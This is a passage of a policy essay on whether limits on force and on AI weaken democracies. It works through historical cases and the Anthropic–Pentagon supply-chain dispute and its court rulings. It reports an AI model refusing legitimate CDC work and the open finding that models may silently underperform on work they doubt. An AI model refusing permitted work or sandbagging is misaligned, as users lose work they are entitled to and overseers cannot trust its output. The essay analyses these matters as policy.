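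The democratic advantage in war also depends on how outcomes are scored. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, showed that it is no longer statistically significant once draws count as an outcome. He also examined Vietnam, where Lyndon Johnson's senior officials expected a long and damaging stalemate and escalated anyway. Johnson feared that pulling out would cause a backlash and wreck his domestic programme, so in this case answering to voters pushed a leader into a bad war. Reiter says Vietnam may be an exception and defends scoring wars by whether each side met its military goals. He argues that scoring them by long-term benefit would also turn many autocratic victories into defeats, including Germany's conquests of 1940. The data are also less reliable than either side once assumed. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*,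 found that more than 30 percent of the 95 wars in the standard data set needed a correction to something basic, such as who started the war or who won.

The democratic advantage also seems to shrink as a war continues, and after about eighteen months it may pass to the autocracy. Nakao (2026), in *Democratic victory and war duration*, models two possible reasons. Democracies may fight less well as time passes, or their leaders may take longer to surrender because voters would punish them for quickly breaking a commitment. In the second case, long wars would include many that a democracy was already losing. The first explanation would imply a disadvantage for a democracy in a long war with China, but the second would be little evidence of how well it could fight.

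Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, avoided some of these problems by studying 223 twentieth-century battles instead of whole wars. They measured how many soldiers the attacker lost for each defender killed. When they controlled only for numbers and equipment, more democratic armies did better. They then added years of schooling, recent coups and a rough measure of culture based on each country's main religion, which raised the share of the variation that their model explained from 4 to 42 percent. With these controls, more democratic armies did worse.

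This is the best statistical evidence for the objection, but it depends heavily on the culture measure. Much of that measure's explanatory power comes from a few pairings, such as Israel against its Arab neighbours and the United States against Japan and North Korea. Without the measure, democracy no longer had a significant effect in either direction. Whether or not the model included culture, attackers whose country had suffered more coups than the defender's in the previous five years lost more soldiers for each one they killed. Rulers who fear coups often weaken their own armies on purpose. If limits on AI make coups less likely, they might therefore protect military effectiveness, though a history of coups may also be a sign of other weaknesses.

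Biddle and Long leave open whether democracy helps an army, because nobody knows whether democracy produces educated soldiers and loyal generals or results from them. If it produces them, it still helps an army on balance, but if it results from them, its own contribution is negative.

None of this evidence can show the effect of a single limit. A democracy fights under many rules, and if one were ruinous and another very useful, its win rate might look the same as if neither mattered. Narrower comparisons have similar problems. Lytvyn and Demchenko (2026), in *Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War*, examined 59 wars between 1919 and 2020 and found that parliamentary systems won most often, especially democratic ones, but they left out wealth and alliances. The statistics do count against the sweeping claim that constrained governments lose wars. Even Desch, a sharp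 critic of the idea that democracies fight better, concludes that they have no particular advantage or disadvantage.

### Holding fire in Iraq and Afghanistan

Limits on force within a war are a much more specific constraint than a form of government. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders restricted firepower to spare civilians while their enemies bombed markets. If one-sided limits are a handicap, these restrictions should have helped the insurgents.

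In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro used military records of insurgent attacks in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and a database of civilian deaths, both sorted by district and week, to test whether attacks rose or fell after each side killed civilians. Insurgent attacks in a district increased after the American-led Coalition killed civilians there and decreased after insurgents did. The reaction varied with local loyalties. People in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support, did not seem to punish insurgents for killing civilians, and the reaction against the Coalition did not appear in mixed areas.

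Condra and Shapiro explain this by civilians' choice to share or withhold what they know about insurgents. A shopkeeper who saw someone bury a bomb, for example, can tell the soldiers or keep quiet. In later work that supports this explanation, Andrew Shaver and Shapiro found that Iraqis gave the Coalition fewer tips after Coalition forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

The effect in Afghanistan was larger and slower. Condra, Shapiro, Joseph Felter and Radha Iyengar compared districts with similar histories of violence in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). A typical incident, in which international forces killed about two civilians, led to six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The researchers attributed the increase to revenge and found no such effect in Iraq. The later Iraqi result, which concerns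 the weeks just after a killing, may therefore depend on the time span examined.

In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), Felter, a former special forces officer, and Shapiro defended "courageous restraint", the policy of asking soldiers in Afghanistan to hold fire when civilians might be hit, even at some risk to themselves. General Stanley McChrystal had tightened the rules on using force in July 2009, especially for air strikes on houses. The United Nations counted 828 civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. If avoiding an incident in which civilians are harmed also prevents several attacks, a soldier who accepts the immediate risk of holding fire may make his unit safer later.

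But it's hard to see that gain in the overall course of the war. Coalition deaths rose from about 520 in 2009 to about 710 in 2010. President Obama was sending tens of thousands more troops into Taliban strongholds at the time, so neither this rise nor the fall in civilian deaths shows whether restraint worked. Some soldiers thought the rules were getting them killed. At Ganjgal in September 2009, a trapped force of Afghans and Americans repeatedly requested artillery support, but officers at a headquarters refused, and five Americans died. Army investigators blamed negligent officers, while an American captain who had fought there blamed the rules.

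Respectable evidence also suggests that brutality can work. Jason Lyall, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. Russia had far fewer scruples in Chechnya than the United States had in Afghanistan, and it ended up in control of Chechnya. How much restraint helps therefore depends on the war, perhaps on whether civilians have a real choice about which side to help.

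The case for restraint as a tactic is weaker in a war between great powers. Insurgents hide among civilians who can give them away, but a satellite can find a destroyer or a tank brigade without anyone's help. A state also replaces its losses through conscription and factories, so civilian anger adds little to its strength. Speed matters more when the enemy has missiles. Restraint could still keep allies' support or stop a war from escalating, but the studies of Iraq and Afghanistan didn't measure either effect. They show that the military benefits of limiting force can make up for the drawbacks when the enemy depends on civilians' silence.

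### Biological weapons

In November 1969, after the United States had spent more than 25 years developing biological weapons, President Nixon announced that it would give them up and confine its research to defence. By early 1973 it had destroyed its stocks of germs and toxins, including anthrax. It did this without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same.

Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. But germs act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect one's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that America had the most to lose from a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poor countries could copy. Nixon's generals didn't much want the weapons, and he gave them up partly in the hope that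 other countries would never build them.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention almost exactly as critics of one-sided limits would predict. The treaty, which it signed in 1972, banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, as cover for a vast expansion of its weapons work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

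The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years, while the United States kept its word and knew very little about the cheating. American restraint did not lead the Soviets to follow suit, or even convince their scientists that it was real. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he toured their old facilities in December 1991 and saw that they had no weapons programme.

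Yet it is hard to find anything that the Soviet Union gained from its biological weapons. It never used them against the United States, and it got no known diplomatic concession from a programme it had to keep secret. American nuclear weapons probably provided the deterrence that American biological weapons would have. Of the objection's five premises, the third holds here, since the Soviet Union accepted no equivalent limit in practice. The second and fourth look weak, since the United States had a substitute and the gap had no visible effect on its security.

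That verdict depends partly on luck. If deterrence had failed, American hospitals would have faced strains that Soviet scientists had bred to resist antibiotics. A country with its own secret weapons programme might have understood the danger better and prepared better defences. The benefits are also uncertain. Most countries have joined the convention and never built biological weapons, but Iraq and South Africa both had programmes in the 1980s, and many of the states that never built them might not have wanted them anyway.

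### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is a more direct test because armies that expected to fight a land war gave up a weapon they valued. Landmines are also a crude form of autonomous weapon, since an armed mine explodes when someone steps on it, without a soldier deciding to attack that person.

More than 160 countries joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States did not. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, held out until 2012 and then destroyed over a million mines. It kept its anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off himself, both of which the treaty allows. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also joined. These countries could still defend themselves, but they lost a cheap way to slow down infantry and to stop enemy engineers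 from clearing the anti-vehicle mines.

Russia kept a stockpile of many millions of anti-personnel mines and used mines on a vast scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its minefields did much to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023, though they also contained anti-vehicle mines, and artillery and drones contributed too. Ukraine was a party to the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but it accepted American ones in late 2024 and announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty did not allow it to withdraw during the war, because a state that is at war when its six-month notice runs out stays bound until the fighting ends.

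In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland's government said two weeks later that it planned to leave too. All five countries gave notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between late December 2025 and February 2026. Officials in Finland and Lithuania told Reuters that they expected to begin producing mines in 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

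This is the strongest historical example supporting the objection. Five democracies close to the threat, with good reason to assess it carefully, decided that a limit Russia had never accepted was making them less safe. They based that decision on what they had learned from the war in Ukraine. The case also shows that a limit can impose costs even after a country abandons it, because Finland now has to replace mines it paid to destroy.

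Still, their decision is evidence of what their governments feared, but not of how much the mines would help. Russia didn't attack any of the five while they were bound by the treaty. In a review published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1996, military experts examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. The Red Cross was campaigning for a ban, and the review predates the war in Ukraine, so it deserves some caution. Mines also go on killing after a war ends. The campaigners' annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, counted at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2023, and 84 percent of those whose status was known were civilians.

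The exit clause saved the five states from a worse handicap. They kept the limit while the danger seemed remote and dropped it when the danger grew, with several years of warning and an alliance behind them. Ukraine had no such alliance, and by the time it wanted to leave, it had no legal right to do so. A state that expects to need an exit clause should therefore make sure it can still use the clause after a war has started, although rivals will then trust the limit less.

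### American surveillance after 1975

The nearest precedent for limits on domestic use of AI comes from the 1970s, when Congress and the Justice Department restricted American intelligence agencies. A Senate committee led by Frank Church reported that the CIA had been opening Americans' mail, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been reading their telegrams, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King. In 1976, the attorney general set guidelines that restricted FBI investigations of domestic groups. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

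The agencies could no longer wiretap people at home on the president's word alone, but they could still spy freely abroad, and the act's special court approved nearly every application they made. The Soviet security service, the KGB, had no such limits. It recruited officers inside both the CIA and the FBI and ran them for years. One of them, Aldrich Ames, went uncaught far more because his CIA colleagues ignored his sudden wealth than because of any warrant rule. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991 with its surveillance powers intact. It is hard to argue that American limits either won the Cold War or nearly lost it.

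The serious damage came later and unexpectedly, from a barrier between intelligence agents and prosecutors that people called "the wall". Courts had read the 1978 act as allowing its wiretaps only when their main purpose was to gather intelligence. Justice Department lawyers worried that if prosecutors steered such a wiretap, a judge might throw out the evidence. The Ames investigation made them more worried, and in 1995 the department issued procedures governing contact between agents and prosecutors, which led to the wall.

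The 9/11 Commission found in its 2004 report that these procedures were "almost immediately misunderstood and misapplied." Agents came to believe that they could share almost no intelligence with criminal investigators, even material unrelated to the special court. They grew more nervous when the court barred an FBI supervisor from appearing before it because of errors in applications.

In late August 2001, the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a man with links to al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An agent in New York investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS *Cole* asked to join the search. Headquarters refused because he was a criminal investigator and the information came from intelligence. He wrote back angrily that someday someone would die. On 11 September, Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

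The commission concluded that everyone involved had been confused about the rules. The agent could have joined the search, since Mihdhar was wanted in connection with the *Cole* case and the NSA had already agreed to pass on its information. A mistaken belief about the limit stopped him, rather than the limit as written. This distinction does little to weaken the objection, because complicated rules with penalties for mistakes make officials cautious, and they will sometimes give up more than the law requires. Anyone who designs a limit on AI has to account for that loss, which can be very large, given what happened in 2001.

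No one knows whether the agent would have found Mihdhar in the two weeks that were left. The commission also listed failures that had nothing to do with the wall. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Mihdhar held an American visa but didn't put him on a watchlist until August 2001, though no privacy law had prevented it from doing so earlier.

Congress removed the wall within two months of the attacks by loosening the purpose test, and in 2002 a higher court ruled that the 1978 act had never required it. The country could therefore remove the harmful restriction and still require approval from the special court. The government also went much further and began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which those records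 made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Sharing what the agencies already knew would apparently have been more useful than collecting phone records in bulk.

### Where AI differs from germs, mines and wiretaps

Germ weapons sat in storage, so America lost little practice by giving them up. An army that avoids AI for five years and then changes its mind can buy the software at once, but its officers will still need time to learn when to distrust it. In this respect, the objection that limits handicap democracies is stronger for AI than for any of the historical bans, especially where a limit keeps soldiers from training with a system at all.

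Nuclear weapons are also a poorer substitute for AI than they were for biological weapons. The United States could credibly threaten to destroy Moscow in response to a plague attack on American cities, but a nuclear threat is not a credible response to a rival whose drones find targets ten minutes sooner in a limited war. An army that gives up AI targeting would have to replace it with a roughly similar capability.

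But most limits on AI are much narrower than those bans. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapon, and Finland destroyed its landmines. A law against using AI to profile citizens removes one use and leaves the model in service, so a legislature could repeal a mistaken law without having to rebuild any weapons. The practical difficulty is writing the limit clearly enough for a tired official to understand. The rules behind the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations were not clear enough.

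Cheating on limits to military AI would probably be even harder to detect than it was in the Soviet case. Anthrax escaped and killed people, and mines leave craters and amputees, but a software change that lets a drone act without human approval may leave no trace outside the drone. Existing international declarations on military AI don't provide for inspections. A democracy that adopts a battlefield limit because of a rival's promise should therefore ask whether it could live with the limit if the promise were false. The limit on germ weapons turned out to be tolerable despite Soviet cheating because of the nuclear deterrent.

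The other big difference between landmines and AI is how fast the technology changes. Finland had more than three years between the invasion of Ukraine and its decision to leave the landmine treaty, and a mine from 2012 would still have worked in 2025. If AI keeps improving as fast as it has lately, a state might not discover that it needs to drop a limit until its rival is already a generation ahead. That is a reason to review battlefield limits often, but a much weaker reason to reopen a ban on spying on one's own citizens.

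## A test of developer limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In all of these historical cases, a government accepted a limit on itself. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of what happens when an AI supplier insists on a limit and the military rejects it. It is also unusually well documented, because the lawsuits put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record.

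### From trusted supplier to "supply-chain risk"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose statement of facts is largely undisputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

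Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the Pentagon. By January 2026, its policy let the military use Claude for purposes that included analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email from early December to early March.

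Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. More than once, he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many of his other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national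 defence needs. It is hard to believe that Anthropic was both dangerous and indispensable, as the two threats implied.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts within a week.

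### Contract terms, refusals and quiet failures

Claude's "guardrails" work in different ways, and how each one works determines how much it can reduce an army's capability. Both sides talked about them as if they were one thing.

The two disputed prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. If an analyst had told Claude Gov to sort through the location records of a million Americans, the contract would not have stopped it. Anthropic might have found out from a leak, and could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version.

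Such a contract term still has some force, because government lawyers generally tell officials to comply with contracts. Officials can also give up more than a rule requires when they are unsure where it stops, as happened with the wall between intelligence agents and prosecutors. A limit on "mass surveillance" could have the same effect because the phrase is vague. But a contract term restrains only a government that is willing to keep it, and would probably not deter someone planning to seize power.

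Refusals trained into a model don't depend on the customer's good faith. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes how Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written constitution that includes values such as privacy and political freedom.

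This kind of limit did get in the government's way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, made for the general public, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, which an email in the record described as "almost resolved". The district court found no sign that the CDC blamed malice or even carelessness. Still, this is the clearest case in the record of a developer limit removing a useful capability, and it involved neither of the prohibitions in dispute.

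A model can also accept work it has doubts about and do it less well without saying so. OpenAI reported this behavior for safety research in November 2026.

| Limit | What stands in the way | Does the user notice? | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer's willingness to keep its word | Yes | Break it, renegotiate it or change supplier |
| Trained refusal | The model | Usually | A version with different training, or another model |
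| Silent underperformance | The model | Often not | Comparing its work with that of other models |

An any-lawful-use clause covers only the top row. A supplier can sign one and still deliver a model that refuses lawful work or does it badly.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Even if the developer is not hostile, the difficulty of inspecting a model is a real problem. An army can take a shell apart to see whether it will explode, but nobody can yet read a large model's internal numbers and be sure what it will do. A trained tendency to refuse might therefore appear only in a situation the testers never thought of.

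Michael pointed to two episodes. In a sworn declaration, he said that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. Taken literally, that would be an absurd way to run a war, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for someone in San Francisco to pick up the phone, even if they would probably say yes.

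The other episode followed the American operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling, press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and linked the exchange to the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

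The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile, or even difficult. Thayer's institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side of the appeal, argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intent to sabotage. Armed forces worry about foreign-made parts for much the same reason, since a supplier that is friendly today may not stay friendly for all the years the army uses the part.

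Anthropic's strongest reply was that it can't interfere with a model the Pentagon is already running. That answers the fear that Claude could be shut off during a raid, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about the next version. Each new Claude is a separately trained model that replaces the old one, and Anthropic decides how to train it. The district court stressed that the Pentagon and its contractors test every version before approving it, and they can reject one. But rejecting it leaves them with an older model, which is a serious disadvantage in this field. As the appeal judges wrote, the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

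But all this applies to every AI company. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behaviour whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, the clause that Hegseth demanded would not have removed the danger. A limit that is stated openly may even be safer than a hidden one, because a commander who knows what a model won't do can arrange to use something else.

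### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The differences in the statutes' wording mattered a great deal.

| | Defence procurement law, section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
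| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that the 2010 law is about covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly stating its terms and refusing to change them.

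Lin also found very little support for Michael's memo. Nothing in the administrative record explained how a back door into Claude would work, and the government dropped that argument during the case. She saw no evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The December phone-call demand, as Michael described it, was an offer to allow exceptions. That is less troubling, though an exception that requires a phone call is of little use when time is short. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and she found no sign that he had. The government admitted that his order to contractors to drop all business with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

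She wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had earlier leaned toward the government. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the exclusion.

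Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. They read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as meaning only to arrange or control something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the key step in their reasoning, that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company that trains its model to turn down certain work is manipulating the product so as to deny its use, however good its motives. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing government work, and that the argument over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

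They also accepted that Hegseth could make what they called a "clean break". The alternative was to look into every possible use of Claude by every large contractor, which would have been slow and expensive.

The two courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Katsas observed that Amodei had been calling for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave his company more work, and that the Pentagon acted only when he rejected the contract term (extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin observed that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Timing can't really settle this, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The angry language of Hegseth's announcement, including "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", supports Lin's reading, while his repeated demand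 for access for every lawful purpose supports Katsas's.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law did not apply to an honest company openly enforcing its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

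According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson also warned that the ruling would force Anthropic's replacement to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. So if other companies drop their limits after seeing what happened to Anthropic, that is poor evidence that they think the limits are unnecessary.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among those who supported the request. One of the supporters' arguments, as summarized in Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, was that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, which contradicts the strategic objection.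 The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

### What the Pentagon lost

On the public evidence, the two prohibitions removed very little capability. The district court's statement of facts describes no mission that they stopped. The Pentagon worked under them for about two years and kept expanding its use of Claude during that time. Anthropic testified that, outside the contract talks, it had heard only praise for the model's performance, and the government did not contradict this.

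So the limits mostly ruled out things the Pentagon might want to do later. If Amodei was right that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, the ban on autonomous warfare took away nothing useful in early 2026, though it could once models improve. A model that can read millions of purchased location records is already useful for surveillance, but it is much less obvious how that surveillance would strengthen the United States against China.

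Other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its published terms barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. According to press reports in April, Google's agreement covers any lawful government purpose. It reportedly also states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto a lawful decision.

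Two of the replacements came with language on the same subjects as Anthropic's prohibitions. But if a term forbids only what Pentagon policy forbids, the Pentagon can loosen it by rewriting the policy. Amodei wanted a fixed limit that was stricter than the law. In a leaked internal memo, he called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

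A new model can be installed quickly (one integration of Google's Gemini took four days), but analysts then have to learn where it makes mistakes, and contractors have to retest whatever they built on the old one. The government's timetable reflected this. Trump called for an immediate end to the use of Claude but allowed six months for it in the same post, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its units up to 180 days. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order.

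That is the best evidence for the Pentagon's worry about dependence. If a department needs months to stop using a product that it has just called a danger to national security, the supplier has real leverage. The delay is also evidence that Claude was good and that some users would notice its loss. There is no public comparison of how well the replacement models do the same classified work, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts are now getting slightly worse answers.

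### The price of the ban

Trump's order removed far more capability than Anthropic's limits had, because it barred agencies from using Claude for any work, not just the two kinds that Anthropic's terms excluded. It also applied to agencies that had no dispute with the company.

The district court's record shows that agencies reacted quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude at once. Officials at the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The health department told employees to work out what depended on Claude and what might replace it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Trade associations representing contractors reported cancelled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray". One of Anthropic's partners moved a project for the Food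 and Drug Administration to a competing model, which shows that Claude can be replaced, at least for ordinary office tasks.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, so the disruption at civilian agencies may have been brief. The Pentagon could also argue that a one-off loss was worth accepting if the example deterred other suppliers from claiming a veto, because that would make them more reliable for years. This argument is weaker because the Pentagon could have left quietly. Ordinary procurement rules let it drop a supplier, and Anthropic had volunteered to help with the move.

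Then, in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the government badly wanted. Anthropic had judged it too capable at hacking for general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Within ten days Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. One official described losing access to the model as "unilateral disarmament". Critics of limits often use that phrase, but in this case the government's own ban threatened its access.

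Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws and found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. That lead is modest by the standards of most military technology, but it was enough to bring officials back to a company that the president had sworn never to deal with again. The episode suggests that relying on substitute suppliers is risky, because for a few months there may have been no comparable model to buy.

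### An earlier refusal: Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier over a matter of principle before. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used software to identify objects such as vehicles in the huge volume of video its drones collected. Google was one of the contractors. After its staff protested, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

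Maven carried on without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the system the project had become. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its promise about weapons in early 2025, and by 2026 it was selling the Pentagon models for classified work. Press reports in 2026 described Claude running inside Palantir's version of Maven, which meant the project again depended partly on a reluctant supplier, this time Anthropic.

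Google's departure may have delayed Maven. No public study has measured the delay, and the project was too young for anyone to say how fast it would have gone otherwise. But the later history rules out any lasting loss, since the Pentagon got the capability even though Google kept its limit for nearly seven years.

Finding a replacement was easier in 2018, though. Recognizing a truck in a video relied on published methods, and plenty of firms could do it competently. Training a leading general-purpose model now costs so much that only a handful of American companies try. A buyer with three or four possible suppliers can replace one difficult vendor, but it has few alternatives left if a second becomes difficult too.

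### When there is nobody else to buy from

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had other vendors. He would have had to accept the terms, compel a company to supply its model, or build on an open model that anyone can download and modify, which would probably have been weaker. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities, and their employers signed with the Pentagon. A shared refusal is hard to maintain when each company can win a large contract by abandoning it, and harder still if the government can exclude those that continue to refuse.

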